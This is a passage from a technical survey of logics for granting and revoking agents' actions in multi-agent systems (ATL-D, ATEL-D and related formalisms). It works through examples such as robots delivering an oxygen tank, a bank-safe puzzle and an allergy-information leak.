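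In another of their examples, agent 2 can ask agent 1 for help or wait. If agent 2 asks, *work* is true at the next step, and if it waits, *rest* is true. The goal is that agent 1 always gets two consecutive steps of rest after work. A static law would have to forbid asking both while *work* is true and while *rest* is true, since otherwise agent 2 could interrupt the rest after one step. But then agent 2 could never ask again once agent 1 had started to rest. A machine with two internal states avoids this by forbidding asking for two steps after each request and then allowing it again.

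Whether a norm depends on the past is separate from whether agents can violate it. Huang and colleagues treat their laws as hard constraints, and Alechina, De Giacomo and colleagues concentrate on regimented norms. Both mention the alternative of attaching costs or sanctions to illegal actions.

ATL-D can also handle norms with memory if the modeller builds the memory into the states. Applying one of Huang and colleagues' laws produces a system whose states each pair a state of the original system with a normative state. The law is static in this larger system, so a revocation can implement it with suitable labels.

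The oxygen tank provides a small example. The ban on the balcony should end once the tank has first reached Bob, but the earlier revocations went on restricting r1 after that. Suppose the modeller adds a label *delivered* that becomes true when the tank first reaches Bob and then stays true. The salon and the balcony now each need two versions, so the model has five states instead of three. After r2 has received the action of going right, the update

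[¬*delivered* ∧ ¬*warm* : *left* → {r1}]⁻

takes *left* from r1 in the salon only until the first delivery, exactly as the rule requires.

This solution has two drawbacks. Each norm with two internal states can double the number of states, so ten such norms can turn one state into 1,024. Even a single law can be large. Huang and colleagues show that, for goals in CTL, an exponential number of normative states is enough in the worst case. The modeller also has to know in advance which past events future norms will depend on, because no ATL-D update can add a state. A designer who thinks of the delivery rule after building the three-state model has to rebuild it.

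### Adding and changing norms

Revoking an action resembles introducing a prohibition, but legislators also relax, replace and repeal norms. *Reasoning about Norms Revision* (Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz, 2018) notes that earlier logics of norm change, including those of Knobbout and colleagues, model only the addition of norms. It proposes comparing sets of norms by the paths that violate them. A revision relaxes the norms if strictly fewer paths violate the new set, and strengthens them if strictly more do.

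They illustrate this with self-driving cars on a 10 km road. The speed limit is 15 km/h, with a fine of €10,000, but the designer also wants every car to leave the road within 35 minutes. A car that obeys the limit needs 40 minutes. The designer could relax the norm by raising the limit to 20 km/h, or by applying it only in heavy traffic or only on the first half of the road.

Dell'Anna and colleagues also suggest keeping the limit and lowering the fine to €5. More cars will then break the rule, which is what the designer needs. ATL-D has no counterpart to this, because an agent either has an action or lacks it. A designer who had regimented the speed limit could only give the fast action back.

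New norms can also conflict with old ones. In *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (2026), the outcome depends on which norm is broader and which is more recent. A later, narrower obligation adds an exception to an earlier prohibition, but a later prohibition that covers everything an earlier obligation requires defeats that obligation completely. Revocations have no such exceptions, so a revoked action stays unavailable until a grant restores it, however specific a later revocation is.

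Updates can also differ in what they forbid. An arrow update is a list of clauses, each of which specifies a condition on a transition's start state, an agent and a condition on its end state. The update keeps only the transitions that satisfy at least one clause. *Arbitrary Arrow Update Logic with Common Knowledge is neither RE nor co-RE* (2017) explains arrow updates in detail.

Because arrow updates can refer to the end state, they can forbid results directly. If this idea were applied to joint moves of the two trains, a law could keep every transition that does not end in a crash, plus the one by which crashed trains stay where they are. It would remove only the three transitions that cause a crash, whereas β1 also removes three harmless ones. But this more precise law would give the trains less guidance. When both are waiting, either may enter the tunnel, but not both, and the law does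 not specify which must wait.

Galimullin and colleagues cite normative arrow update logic (van Ditmarsch, Kuijer and Liu, 2023) as related work. It combines Normative Temporal Logic with arrow updates by treating norms as arrow updates. An algorithm can decide whether any given formula of this logic is true in some model. It is not yet known whether such an algorithm exists for ATL-D.

### Grants and permissions

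Even if revoking an action resembles forbidding it, granting one differs from permitting it. A permission usually lifts a ban on something the agent could already do, whereas a grant gives the agent a new action. For example, nobody lifts a ban when r2 gains the action of going right.

Alechina, De Giacomo and colleagues keep ability and legality apart. Their models record which actions each agent is capable of, and separately which actions each norm makes illegal. An agent's available actions are those it is capable of, minus those that at least one norm makes illegal. Removing a norm deletes only its own list of illegal actions. A grant in ATL-D instead adds the action directly to the availability function:

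| Why a robot lacks an action | After removing one norm | After a grant |
|---|---|---|
| One norm forbids it | has the action | has the action |
| Two norms forbid it | lacks the action | has the action |
| The robot is not capable of it | lacks the action | has the action |

Suppose the building manager and the safety officer each forbid a robot to use the lift. If only the manager withdraws the ban, the robot still may not use the lift. A designer who represents the manager's decision as a grant would unknowingly override the safety officer, because the model produced by revoking the action does not record who forbade it. If the robot does not fit into the lift, the grant would also make it able to use the lift in the model, although permission cannot give it that ability.

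A grant also cannot represent the end of an enforced norm. When the authorities abolish a speed limit, drivers no longer face a fine for speeding, but they could already drive fast. Granting them that action would therefore leave the model unchanged.

Some permissions require revoking other agents' actions. Alechina, De Giacomo and colleagues define a strategic permission as a requirement that certain agents be able to bring something about. Their example is that ambulances should always be able to park in their designated places at a hospital. Giving ambulances the action of parking is not enough, since another car may be in the way. The solution is to forbid all other vehicles to park there.

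A modeller can bring grants closer to permissions by recording the missing information in labels. Let *capable* be true wherever robot r is physically able to use the lift, and let *unsafe* be true wherever the safety officer's ban applies. The manager's decision then becomes

[*capable* ∧ ¬*unsafe* : *useLift* → {r}]⁺

This grant gives the action only to a robot able to use the lift, and only where no other ban applies. It works after earlier revocations because ATL-D updates leave labels unchanged. But the modeller has to add such labels for every agent, action and source of norms before the first update, and rewrite the condition whenever a new authority issues a ban.

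## What agents know after actions are granted or revoked

In ATL-D, agents always know which state they are in. A real robot may not know which room it is in, and a person who loses a permission may not hear about it. Galimullin and colleagues therefore extend their logic to ATEL-D, in which an update can change what agents know as well as what they can do.

### Observation relations

A model of ATEL-D is a concurrent game structure with an observation relation ∼_a for each agent a. This is an equivalence relation, and v ∼_a w means that agent a cannot tell the states v and w apart.

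The logic also has a knowledge operator. K_a φ ("agent a knows that φ") is true in a state if φ is true in every state that agent a cannot tell apart from it. These include the state itself, so agents can only know things that are true.

In a new version of the oxygen-tank example, each robot has one sensor:

| Robot | Sensor | Can recognise | Cannot tell apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| r1 | Wi-Fi signal, strong only in Bob's room | Bob's room | salon and balcony |
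| r2 | temperature, warm only on the balcony | balcony | salon and Bob's room |

In the salon, robot r2 knows that the tank is not in the heat, but robot r1 does not. Robot r1 knows that the tank has not reached Bob, but r2 does not.

The model has to give an agent the same actions in all states that it cannot tell apart. Van der Hoek and Wooldridge (2003), in *Cooperation, Knowledge, and Time*, already described this as a reasonable constraint on rational agents when they introduced ATEL, the combination of ATL and knowledge on which ATEL-D builds. An agent that chooses between actions has to know what its options are. The following formula is therefore true in every state (↔ means "if and only if"):

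has(a, α) ↔ K_a has(a, α)

An agent also always knows which actions it lacks. But it may not know which actions others have, or what its own actions will do. In the salon, r1 knows that it can go left. It does not know whether going left together with r2 would take the tank to the balcony or to Bob, because it cannot rule out that they are already on the balcony, where going left would take the tank to Bob.

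### Strategies that agents can find and carry out

Jamroga and Ågotnes, in *Constructive Knowledge*, use a bank robbery to show why ordinary strategies do not work for such agents. A banker sets the code of a safe to 0 or 1. A robber, who cannot tell which code was set, then types one of the two numbers. The right number opens the safe, and the wrong one locks the robber in the vault.

Under an ordinary strategy, the robber can type 0 if the code is 0 and 1 if the code is 1. The original version of ATEL allows this strategy, so the robber counts as able to open the safe. But the robber could not carry it out without knowing the code. Later logics therefore allow only uniform strategies, which pick the same action in all states the agent cannot tell apart. Before the banker sets the code, the robber has no uniform strategy that is sure to open the safe.

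Uniformity alone does not solve the problem. Once the banker has set the code to 0, the strategy "type 0 whatever the code is" is uniform and opens the safe. The robber has thus gained an ability by waiting, without learning anything. Jamroga and Ågotnes separate four levels of ability, each of which implies the next:

1. The agent has a uniform strategy that works, and knows which one it is.
2. The agent knows that some uniform strategy works, but perhaps not which one.
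3. The agent has a uniform strategy that works, but may not know this.
4. The agent may happen to act in a way that works, even if no uniform strategy describes it.

After the banker has left, the robber is at level 2. If the goal concerns only the next state, levels 3 and 4 coincide, because only one choice matters and a strategy can repeat it in every state that looks the same.

To require level 1, one can change the paths that a strategy has to cover. Jamroga and Ågotnes describe a logic by Schobbens in which ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ has the following meaning: the members of A have uniform strategies that achieve the goal on every path from every state that at least one member cannot tell apart from the actual one. The robber then fails, because typing 0 does not open the safe if the code is 1. (For the empty coalition, the definition must name the actual state separately. Otherwise there would be no paths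 to check, and every safety claim would be true.)

Bulling and Jamroga (2013), in *Comparing variants of strategic ability*, distinguish between having a way to enforce a goal "objectively" and being able to find the right strategy oneself. They prove that most of the standard variants of strategic ability produce different logics, meaning that different sets of formulas are true in all models.

The printed definition of ATEL-D follows the objective reading, under which a strategy has to succeed only on paths from the actual state. Galimullin and colleagues replace ordinary strategies with uniform ones but keep the rest of the ATL-D clause. Their discussion of the oxygen tank, however, requires success from every state that the robots cannot distinguish from the actual one, and whether the example works depends on which reading is used.

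### Updates that inform

An update in ATEL-D involves two sets of agents, A and B. The formula [φ : α → A, B]⁺ψ means that ψ is true after α is granted to the agents in A wherever φ is true. The agents in A and B also learn from the update whether φ is true. Revocations have the same form, with a minus sign.

The actions change exactly as in ATL-D. To inform an agent, the update cuts the links in its observation relation between states where φ is true and states where it is false. If the update has several clauses φᵢ : αᵢ → Aᵢ, Bᵢ, the new relation is as follows:

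v ∼′_a w if v ∼_a w, and v and w agree on φᵢ for every clause i in which a belongs to Aᵢ or Bᵢ

A short argument shows that agents still know their own actions afterwards:

1. Suppose v ∼′_a w. Then v ∼_a w was true before the update, so a had the same actions in v and w.
2. The states v and w agree on the condition of every clause that targets a. The update therefore targets the same actions of a in both.
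3. Adding the same actions to equal sets gives equal sets. So does removing them. If a revocation would take the agent's last action, it fails in both states.

By choosing A and B, a designer can model several kinds of update:

- **Semi-private (B is empty).** Only the agents whose actions the update targets learn whether the condition is true. The others know that these agents have learned it, but do not learn the answer.
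- **Public (B contains everyone).** When a chess player promotes a pawn, the opponent sees the new piece as well.
- **In between.** The update informs some other agents, such as the teammates of a player who gains a move.
- **Purely informative (A is empty).** Nobody's actions change, but the agents in B learn whether the condition is true.

The last kind resembles a public announcement in dynamic epistemic logic. A classic announcement of φ removes every state where φ is false, so one can only announce truths. ATEL-D keeps all the states and only cuts links between them, so an update can be carried out in any state. Where φ is false, the agents learn that it is false.

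Agents learn whether the condition was true before the update, but the update may change whether it is true. Suppose the designer grants *right* to r2 on the condition ¬has(r2, *right*). Afterwards r2 has the action in every state, so the condition is false in all of them.

Updates never add links, so an agent that knew a fact expressed by a label still knows it after any grant or revocation. Even if a later grant returns an action that the agent had lost, the agent keeps what it learned from the loss.

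### The oxygen tank with two sensors

The tank is in the salon, and the robots' goal is to get it to Bob in one step. This is impossible at first because robot r2 cannot go right. Galimullin and colleagues try three grants.

In the version without uncertainty, granting *right* to r2 everywhere was enough. The robots learn nothing from this grant about where they are, because its condition is true in every state. From the salon both robots would have to go right, and from the balcony both would have to go left. Robot r1 cannot tell these places apart, so it does not know which way to go.

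Granting *right* to robot r2 outside Bob's room lets r2 learn whether it is in that room. Together with its temperature sensor, this lets r2 recognise all three places. Robot r1 still cannot tell the salon from the balcony. Informing r1 as well would make no difference, since r1 already recognises Bob's room.

When r2 is granted *right* only in the salon (the condition ¬*atBob* ∧ ¬*warm*) and r1 is informed, both robots learn whether they are in the salon, so each can recognise all three places. They can then choose the correct moves everywhere, since r2 needs to go right only in the salon.

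Galimullin and colleagues state that the first two grants fail and the third succeeds. The table shows whether the robots can get the tank from the salon to Bob in one step under each reading of ability:

| Grant of *right* to r2 | Success needed only from the salon | Success needed from every state that either robot considers possible |
|---|---|---|
| None | no | no |
| Everywhere | yes | no |
| Outside Bob's room | yes | no |
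| Only in the salon, informing r1 | yes | yes |

Their claims match the right-hand column, but their definition gives the results in the middle column. Under that definition, "both always go right" is a uniform strategy that takes the tank from the salon to Bob after either of the first two grants. The robots cannot know that this strategy works, but the definition does not require them to.

Another claim depends on the same choice. Galimullin and colleagues state that before any grant, both robots know that they cannot get the tank to Bob in one step. Under the printed definition, neither knows this. Robot r1 considers it possible that they are on the balcony, where going left would take the tank to Bob. Robot r2 considers it possible that they are already in Bob's room, where they could keep the tank. If ability requires success from every state that looks possible, both robots know that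 they cannot do it.

So the example needs Schobbens's stronger clause. The argument that agents know their own actions is unaffected, since it does not mention strategies.

The stronger clause also shows that the first grant was closer to success than it looks. It fails only because r1 cannot tell the salon from the balcony. A purely informative update that tells r1 whether it is warm removes this obstacle:

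[⊤ : *right* → {r2}, ∅]⁺ [*warm* : *right* → ∅, {r1}]⁺ ⟨⟨{r1, r2}⟩⟩X *atBob*

This formula is true in all three places. Robot r2 still cannot tell the salon from Bob's room, but it can go right in both. If the tank is already with Bob, r1 goes left and the tank stays where it is.

r2's sensor measures exactly the missing information, so r2 could supply it. Jamroga and Ågotnes raise this possibility in an example about a gang of robbers, who may or may not be able to talk before they act. If they can, the relevant knowledge is what they have after pooling their information. If the two robots pooled their readings, they could always work out where they are, and the first grant would be enough.

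Although neither robot knows where it is, both know in advance that the third grant would work, because it would work in every state. Galimullin and colleagues suggest that a robot could use such knowledge to ask an administrator for the update. The administrator, or some device, would then have to know whether the robots are in the salon.

### Informing or inferring

An ATEL-D update informs the agents it targets even if their actions do not change. For example, r2 starts with only one action, *left*. If a designer tries to revoke *left* wherever the tank is in Bob's room, the revocation fails, but r2 still learns whether the tank is there.

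Galimullin and colleagues mention an alternative in which agents infer the condition from a change in their actions. Their rule keeps a link between two states if the states agree on the condition or the agent already has action α in both. An agent that receives an action it already had therefore learns nothing.

The rule suits grants but not revocations. Suppose a robot has *left* and *right* in two states that it cannot tell apart, and a designer revokes *left* in one of them. The rule would keep the link between the states, since the robot had *left* in both. The robot would then have different actions in states that it cannot tell apart, which the model does not allow. For revocations, the exception should instead cover agents that *lack* α in both states.

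A simpler rule covers both cases: keep a link if, after the update, the agent has the same actions in both states. It also handles failed revocations and updates with several clauses. The next table compares it with ATEL-D's rule for an agent that the update targets and that could not previously tell whether the condition was true:

| Update | Before the update, the agent has | Learns the condition in ATEL-D | Can infer the condition |
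|---|---|---|---|
| Grant of α | other actions only | yes | yes |
| Grant of α | α already | yes | no |
| Revocation of α | α and other actions | yes | yes |
| Revocation of α | other actions only | yes | no |
| Revocation of α | α only | yes | no |

Galimullin and colleagues prefer to inform agents explicitly because this lets the logic express public announcements. Their alternative applies the same exception to the agents in B, so it cannot inform an agent that already has α in both states. This would undo their solution to the tank problem, because robot r1 can already go right everywhere and so would no longer learn from the third grant whether it is in the salon. One could avoid this by letting the agents in A infer the condition and informing the agents in B explicitly.

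### Laws with goals about knowledge

Van der Hoek and colleagues named knowledge as an extension of their work on social laws in ATL. *Knowledge and social laws* (Van der Hoek, Roberts and Wooldridge, 2005) adds observation relations to the models, so that a social law can have goals about what agents know or do not know. A goal might be that one agent can bring about certain knowledge in another, or that an agent with certain knowledge behaves in a certain way.

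ATEL provides the language for such goals. Van der Hoek and Wooldridge give an example from security, in which two agents should be able to share a secret without revealing it to a third. The core of the requirement is

⟨⟨{a, b}⟩⟩X (K_b φ ∧ ¬K_c φ)

This combines a demand for knowledge with a demand for ignorance. A designer therefore cannot meet it by simply telling everybody more.

Deleting transitions is of limited use for such goals. In the tank model, suppose r2 should know when the tank has reached Bob:

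*atBob* → K_r2 *atBob*

At the start this is false in Bob's room, which r2 cannot tell from the salon. A law that only deletes transitions, leaving the observation relations unchanged, can secure this goal only by keeping the tank away from Bob. An ATEL-D update can secure it directly, because an agent can learn where it is from which actions are available, even if it never uses them. For instance, granting *right* outside Bob's room lets r2 recognise his room as the only place where it cannot go right.

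A law may also guarantee something the agents do not know. For example, the earlier pair of updates, which gave r2 *right* and took *left* from r1 outside Bob's room, keeps the tank off the balcony until it reaches Bob. Robot r1 learns nothing from these updates because it could already recognise Bob's room, so K_r1 ¬*warm* is still false in the salon. A robot that remembered where it started, and that the Wi-Fi signal had been weak ever since, could work out that the tank was not in the heat.

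Besides adding a label that records whether the tank has been delivered, the designer would have to remove the unreachable states before evaluating what r1 knows. Otherwise, the model would still contain a state in which the tank is on the balcony before delivery. No path from the salon leads to that state, but K_r1 covers every state that looks the same to r1, reachable or not.

### What a revocation gives away

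Revocations can reveal information that a designer wanted to keep from the agent. Suppose a doctor d does not know whether a patient is allergic to a drug, and the patient does not want the doctor to know. A hospital system now revokes the action of prescribing the drug wherever the patient is allergic:

[*allergic* : *prescribe* → {d}, ∅]⁻

The doctor learns whether the patient is allergic by losing or keeping the action. This happens even if the doctor has to infer the revocation instead of being informed of it, because the doctor's actions still change. Agents have the same actions in states that they cannot tell apart, so no revocation can remove the action in exactly the states where the patient is allergic and also keep the doctor ignorant of the allergy.

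A designer can avoid the leak by making the condition depend on what the doctor knows. Agents always know whether they know something, because all the states that look the same to d agree on K_d φ. An update with such a condition therefore cuts none of d's links. Two natural versions of this rule are to revoke the action from doctors who know that the patient is allergic, or from all doctors who do not know that the patient is free of the allergy.

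| Condition of the revocation | Uninformed doctor, allergic patient | Uninformed doctor, patient without allergy | Reveals the allergy |
|---|---|---|---|
| *allergic* | cannot prescribe | can prescribe | yes |
| K_d *allergic* | can prescribe | can prescribe | no |
| ¬K_d ¬*allergic* | cannot prescribe | cannot prescribe | no |

The second rule makes a duty depend on what an agent knows, a form that van der Hoek and colleagues mention, but it does not protect the patient from an uninformed doctor. The third protects every allergic patient but denies the drug to others. If the model includes an allergy test, a doctor can prescribe again in the states where a negative result has shown that the patient is not allergic.

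A leak can even give an agent a new ability. If an agent always knows the state, losing an action never helps it achieve a goal about labels on its own, because it has fewer strategies and the other agents have the same actions as before. If the agent is uncertain about the state, losing an action can help it achieve such a goal.

Return to the bank, and add a label *codeZero* for the state in which the code is 0. Suppose the bank tries to improve security by stopping the robber from typing 0 when this is the right code:

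[*codeZero* : *type0* → {robber}, ∅]⁻

If the code is 0, the robber can now only type the wrong number. But if the code is 1, the robber still has both actions and therefore knows that the code is not 0. The robber can then open the safe by typing 1, a strategy the robber could not have identified before the revocation. The bank could prevent this by also revoking *type1* when the code is 1. The robber would still learn the code but could no longer use it.

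A designer who checks only what the banker can guarantee can easily miss such a leak. When the code is 1, the banker could not guarantee that the safe would stay shut even before the update, because the robber might have guessed correctly. In ATL, a coalition can guarantee an outcome only if it can secure that outcome whatever the others do, even if they guess correctly by luck. To find the leak, the designer has to check what the robber knows or can achieve.

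### Ignorance of norms

An agent in ATEL-D always knows when it has lost an action. After any successful revocation of α from a, K_a ¬has(a, α) is true wherever a lost α. This is reasonable if an agent notices its own abilities, but people often do not know the rules that bind them. A driver may miss the sign for a new speed limit. A program may detect that an administrator has withdrawn its access only when its next request fails.

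Agents outside A and B are not as ignorant as the term "semi-private" suggests, either. For example, this formula is true in every state of the tank model:

[⊤ : *right* → {r2}, ∅]⁺ K_r1 has(r2, *right*)

The update does not inform r1, but r2 now has the action in every state that r1 considers possible. Agent r1 may not know whether the condition of an update is true, but it always knows that the update took place. In lawyers' terms, the updates of ATEL-D allow ignorance of fact but not ignorance of law.

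An agent can also know a rule without knowing whether it applies. A robot that reads a notice forbidding robots to go left in Bob's room may still not know which room it is in. But if a designer revokes *left* there, the robot learns whether it is in Bob's room. Every revocation in ATEL-D meets Bench-Capon's standard that agents should be able to tell whether they are complying, because the update supplies any information they lacked. An analyst therefore cannot use the revocation to find out whether the norm would be too hard to follow in practice.

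A modeller can represent ignorance of a rule by leaving the action available and using a label for the prohibition. Each state then needs two versions, one in which the rule is in force and one in which it is not, and the agent cannot tell them apart. Let *banned* be true where action α is forbidden. An agent that could break the rule without knowing it satisfies

has(a, α) ∧ *banned* ∧ ¬K_a *banned*

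The purely informative update [*banned* : α → ∅, {a}]⁺ can then represent announcing the rule. Afterwards the agent knows whether α is forbidden, but can still do it. This separates three things that a revocation combines: whether a rule exists, whether the agent knows about it, and whether the agent can break it. However, an update cannot change the label, so the modeller must include both versions of each state from the beginning.

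We can use uniform strategies to ask whether an agent can comply without knowing which rule is in force. A driver who does not know whether the limit is 30 or 50 km/h can comply by driving at 30. But if the rule could be either to keep left or to keep right, no single action complies with both, so an uninformed driver has no uniform strategy that is sure to comply. The designer then has to announce the rule as well as adopt it.

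The program that discovers too late that it has lost access needs a different model, in which it can still send a request but the result depends on whether it still has access. ATEL-D updates do not change transitions, so the modeller again has to include both results in advance. Capacity ATEL, which Galimullin and colleagues cite as related work, can describe what an agent knows about its own set of actions, but it has no operators for granting or revoking them.

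Some agents are mistaken, not just uncertain, such as an employee who is sure that an old permission is still valid. Knowledge operators cannot represent mistaken beliefs, because what an agent knows is always true. Galimullin and colleagues suggest replacing knowledge with belief in future work. In *Logics of Temporal-Epistemic Actions*, Renne, Sack and Yap (2014) studied updates that change both how a system develops over time and what agents know and believe about this, including their beliefs about what time it is. Their models use a relation for the passage of time, whereas ATEL-D uses actions and strategies. An account of an agent that wrongly believes it may still do something would have to combine the two approaches.

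## Other logics that change what agents can do

ATL-D changes only which actions each agent has. Related logics change other things, such as who controls a variable, where a transition leads or which states exist. In some of them the formula specifies the change, as in ATL-D, while in others a player chooses the changes as the system runs.

### Handing over a variable

*Reasoning about the Transfer of Control* (van der Hoek, Walther and Wooldridge, 2010) presents a logic in which power means control over Boolean variables, each of which exactly one agent can change. The formula ◇_C φ means that the members of C can set their own variables so that φ becomes true while all other variables stay as they are. This is weaker than ability in ATL, where a coalition has to succeed whatever the other agents do.

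The update i ⇝_p j means that agent i gives variable p to agent j. Agent i can do this only if it controls p, and the value of p stays the same. Suppose agent 1 controls p and q, which are both true, and agent 2 controls r, which is false. Agent 2 cannot make ¬p ∧ r true, because it cannot change p. Once agent 1 has handed over p, it can:

⟨1 ⇝_p 2⟩ ◇_2 (¬p ∧ r)

Once agent 1 transfers the variable p to another agent, it can no longer change p. A grant in ATL-D takes no action away from anyone, so when r2 gains the action *right*, r1 keeps it too. Transfers, unlike grants, therefore never change what all the agents can do together, and can always be undone by giving the variable back.

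Transfers can form small programs with tests, choices and loops. In one such program, agent i gives away its variables one at a time until agent j can achieve φ. ATL-D has no loops, so a designer who wants to repeat a revocation until nothing changes has to write out every repetition.

Van der Hoek and colleagues call the ability to set variables first-order control. Second-order control is an agent's power to change what other agents control by handing variables over. This suits delegation, as when a manager passes a decision to a deputy. However, the notation does not distinguish giving a variable away from having it taken, since it records only who had the variable before and who has it afterwards.

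In *A dynamic logic of normative systems*, Herzig, Lorini and colleagues embed the underlying logic of control in a logic of assignments to variables. They also add constitutive rules, which define what counts as what within an institution. For example, an auction may have a rule that raising a hand counts as a bid.

### The power to dictate the next step

*Dynamic Coalition Logic* (Galimullin and Ågotnes, 2021) proposes updates that give a single agent the power to force an outcome, or take such a power away. It builds on coalition logic, the part of ATL whose only temporal operator is "next".

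The grant (φ, a, ψ)⁺ applies in every state where φ is true. There, agent a receives a new action for each state where ψ is true, which leads to that state whatever the other agents do. Unlike a grant in ATL-D, this one creates both the action and its result.

In their example, a host can pour coffee for both people, pour only for itself, or do nothing, while the guest can only wait. An update then lets the guest get coffee whenever it has none. The host keeps all its actions but loses the power to keep the guest without coffee. Every such grant likewise overrides all the other agents.

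For this reason, one update cannot make two agents dictators in the same state. *Dictatorial Dynamic Coalition Logic*, an extended version of the same work, treats such an update as impossible to carry out. Two successive updates can make both agents dictators, but the later dictator overrides the earlier one. If an update u is impossible, [u]φ is true for every φ. A designer should therefore check ⟨u⟩φ, which also requires that u can be carried out.

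A revocation in this logic lists the powers to *keep* and removes every other dictatorial power from every agent. Suppose the guest has gained the power to get rid of the host's coffee at any time, and a new policy meant to protect the host lets the guest keep only those powers that leave the host's coffee situation as it is. By the definitions, this policy also affects the host, whom the list does not mention. When nobody has coffee, doing nothing is a dictatorial action of the host, since it keeps the host without coffee whatever the guest does. The policy removes this action, so the host has to pour. In ATL-D, a revocation affects only the agents it names.

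The motivating example for this logic is a company whose three directors decide by majority. Bob leaves the board after suspicious transactions, and Ellen replaces him. But under majority rule no single director can force a decision, so Bob's vote is not a dictatorial power, and revoking such powers would not remove it. Granting Ellen a dictatorial power would let her overrule the other two directors. ATL-D fits this case better because a designer can revoke the action of voting from Bob and grant it to Ellen, provided the model specifies in advance how Ellen's votes would count.

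### Policies that create states

*Action Models for Coalition Logic* (Galimullin and Ågotnes, 2022) describes updates that can affect several agents at once and give the system a memory. An action model is a small graph that represents a policy. Each of its states has a condition, and its transitions specify how the policy continues after each joint action.

To apply the policy, one pairs each system state with every policy state whose condition it meets. A joint action leads from one pair to another if both graphs contain the corresponding transition. If the two graphs conflict, the system stays where it is.

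Their example has two agents and two states. The agents receive a prize in one state and nothing in the other. Each agent chooses 0 or 1. If they choose the same number, they move to the other state; otherwise they stay. The policy leaves these rules in place if the first agent starts with 0. If the first agent starts with 1, the policy moves to a stage in which every joint action wins a prize.

Before the update, the agents can always end up without a prize. After it, they can move from the prize state to a situation where they win permanently, if the first agent chooses 1 and the second chooses 0. If both choose 1, the graphs conflict, because the agents would lose the prize under the old rules but the new stage exists only where there is a prize. The agents therefore stay where they are.

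The update changes where actions lead and creates copies of states, which can record the past, but it doesn't give agents new actions or remove any. An action model can thus ban the oxygen tank from the balcony only until the first delivery. ATL-D updates can do this only if the modeller adds states beforehand. Suppose r2 can already go right and the policy has two states for the salon, one for before the delivery and one for after it. In the earlier state, the policy specifies no result if both robots go left, which counts as a conflict, so the tank stays in the salon. Once the tank has been to Bob's room, the policy uses the later state, from which the robots can reach the balcony as usual.

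Coalition logic can describe results only a fixed number of steps ahead, because each "next" covers one step. Expressing "The tank never gets warm before it reaches Bob" would need the operators of ATL.

### Building a model piece by piece

*Changing the Rules of the Game* presents LAMB, the Logic for ATL Model Building, which keeps all the temporal operators of ATL. Every state has a name that formulas can use, and there are three basic updates:

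- change the truth value of one label in a named state;
- redirect one joint action from a named state to another named state;
- add a new state, in which all labels are false and all joint actions lead back to the same state.

For example, suppose two agents each choose a or b, and the system leaves its current state if they choose the same action and stays there otherwise. Neither agent alone can keep it there. If an update redirects the joint action "both choose a" back to the current state, the first agent can keep the system there by always choosing a.

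In LAMB all agents have all actions in every state, so an update cannot take an action away. To regiment a norm, the designer redirects the forbidden transition back to the state where it began. The agents can still attempt the forbidden action, but the state does not change. Because LAMB redirects single joint actions, it can block the transitions that make the two trains crash without blocking any others, as an arrow update can.

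However, this method cannot regiment a ban on staying in place. For example, when a train is forbidden to stay in the tunnel, sending it back to where it was leaves it in the tunnel. The designer would have to redirect the transition elsewhere, and so decide where a train that tries to stay should end up.

*Changing the Rules of the Game* argues that LAMB captures many ideas about norms and shows in detail how LAMB can represent sanctions. The norm in its example fines the two agents whenever they choose different actions. The update creates a copy of each state with the label *fine* and redirects the punishable joint actions to these copies. This takes 13 basic updates, even though the original model has only two states. A larger model would need more updates, because each one refers to particular states by name.

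The label *fine* also does not show which agent is at fault. After the update, the agents can avoid all fines by acting together, but neither can guarantee this alone, because the other may choose differently. To punish only one agent, the designer would need a separate label for each agent's fines and a rule for deciding who is responsible when their choices differ.

### Changes chosen during play

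In all these logics, the formula specifies exactly which change takes place. Another group of logics began with Johan van Benthem's sabotage game, in which a traveller moves through a graph towards a goal and an opponent, the demon, removes a link after each move. *Strategies in Sabotage Games* (Gierasimczuk and Thoft, 2026) uses the example of a train journey from Amsterdam to Copenhagen during which connections may be cancelled. The question is whether the traveller can reach Copenhagen whichever connections the demon removes.

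In obstruction logic, which Catta, Leneutre and Malvone introduced in 2023, each link has a cost. Before each move of the traveller, the demon blocks links up to a given budget, and afterwards they open again. Catta, Galimullin and Mittelmann (2026), in *On Angels and Demons*, present three logics in which the changes are permanent:

- In **Strategic Deconstruction Logic**, a demon removes links.
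- In **Strategic Construction Logic**, a helper called the angel adds links.
- In **Strategic Update Logic**, both act at the same time, either together or against each other.

The budget applies to each move, so the total cost over a long game can exceed it. The demon must always leave the traveller at least one way to go, much as a revocation must leave an agent at least one action.

Whether removals are temporary or permanent matters when the demon can prepare. Suppose a traveller walks through three rooms in a row, and the last room has three dangerous exits and one safe one. The demon can block one exit before each of the traveller's moves. If removals are permanent, the demon can block all three dangerous exits by the time the traveller leaves the last room. If links reopen after every move, only one dangerous exit can be blocked at that point, and the traveller can take another. Similarly,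 a security team can repair a weakness for good or only briefly block access to it. Permanent changes also make formulas harder to check, since an algorithm has to keep track of the altered graphs. Catta and colleagues prove that model checking is PSPACE-complete for the deconstruction logic, whereas obstruction logic needs only polynomial time.

The main example is a computer system with a login page, an error page, a server and an administration module. The user is the traveller and a security engineer plays the demon. With a budget of 2, the engineer can remove both links to the administration module and keep the user out of it forever. A user who enters a wrong password gets stuck on the error page. An angel with a budget of 1 can add a link back to the login page, which lets the user leave but does not force them to.

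The angel and the demon have to cooperate to get a user out of the administration module, because the angel cannot force the user to take a new link and the demon cannot remove the user's only option. The angel first adds a link to the server, and the demon then removes the option of staying. The oxygen tank example similarly needed a grant followed by a revocation.

The angel can also represent an insider who helps an attacker. Suppose the engineer has removed the links to the administration module, and the attacker is on the error page. If the engineer and the insider each have a budget of 2, the insider can build a new route to the module faster than the engineer can cut it. If the insider has a budget of only 1, the engineer can keep the attacker out.

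An ATL-D formula cannot express such a contest by repeating an update. In ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G [u]φ, for example, the update applies to the same original model at each state of the path, so the changes do not accumulate. In the game logics, each change builds on the earlier ones, and the demon can respond to where the traveller goes.

An analyst can also describe the game in ordinary ATL by making each state record which links remain. Gierasimczuk and Thoft do this in ATL*, a version of ATL in which temporal operators combine freely. But the model grows quickly with the graph. A graph with 3 places and 3 links gives 24 states, and one with 20 places and 40 links gives about 22 trillion.

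### Fixed but unknown actions

Sometimes an agent's actions stay the same, but the other agents do not know what they are. *Capacity ATL* (Ballot, Malvone and colleagues, 2023) models this with capacities, which are sets of actions. Each agent secretly receives or chooses a capacity at the start and keeps it throughout. A tennis player, for instance, may not know at first whether an opponent is left-handed, but can find out during the match and adapt.

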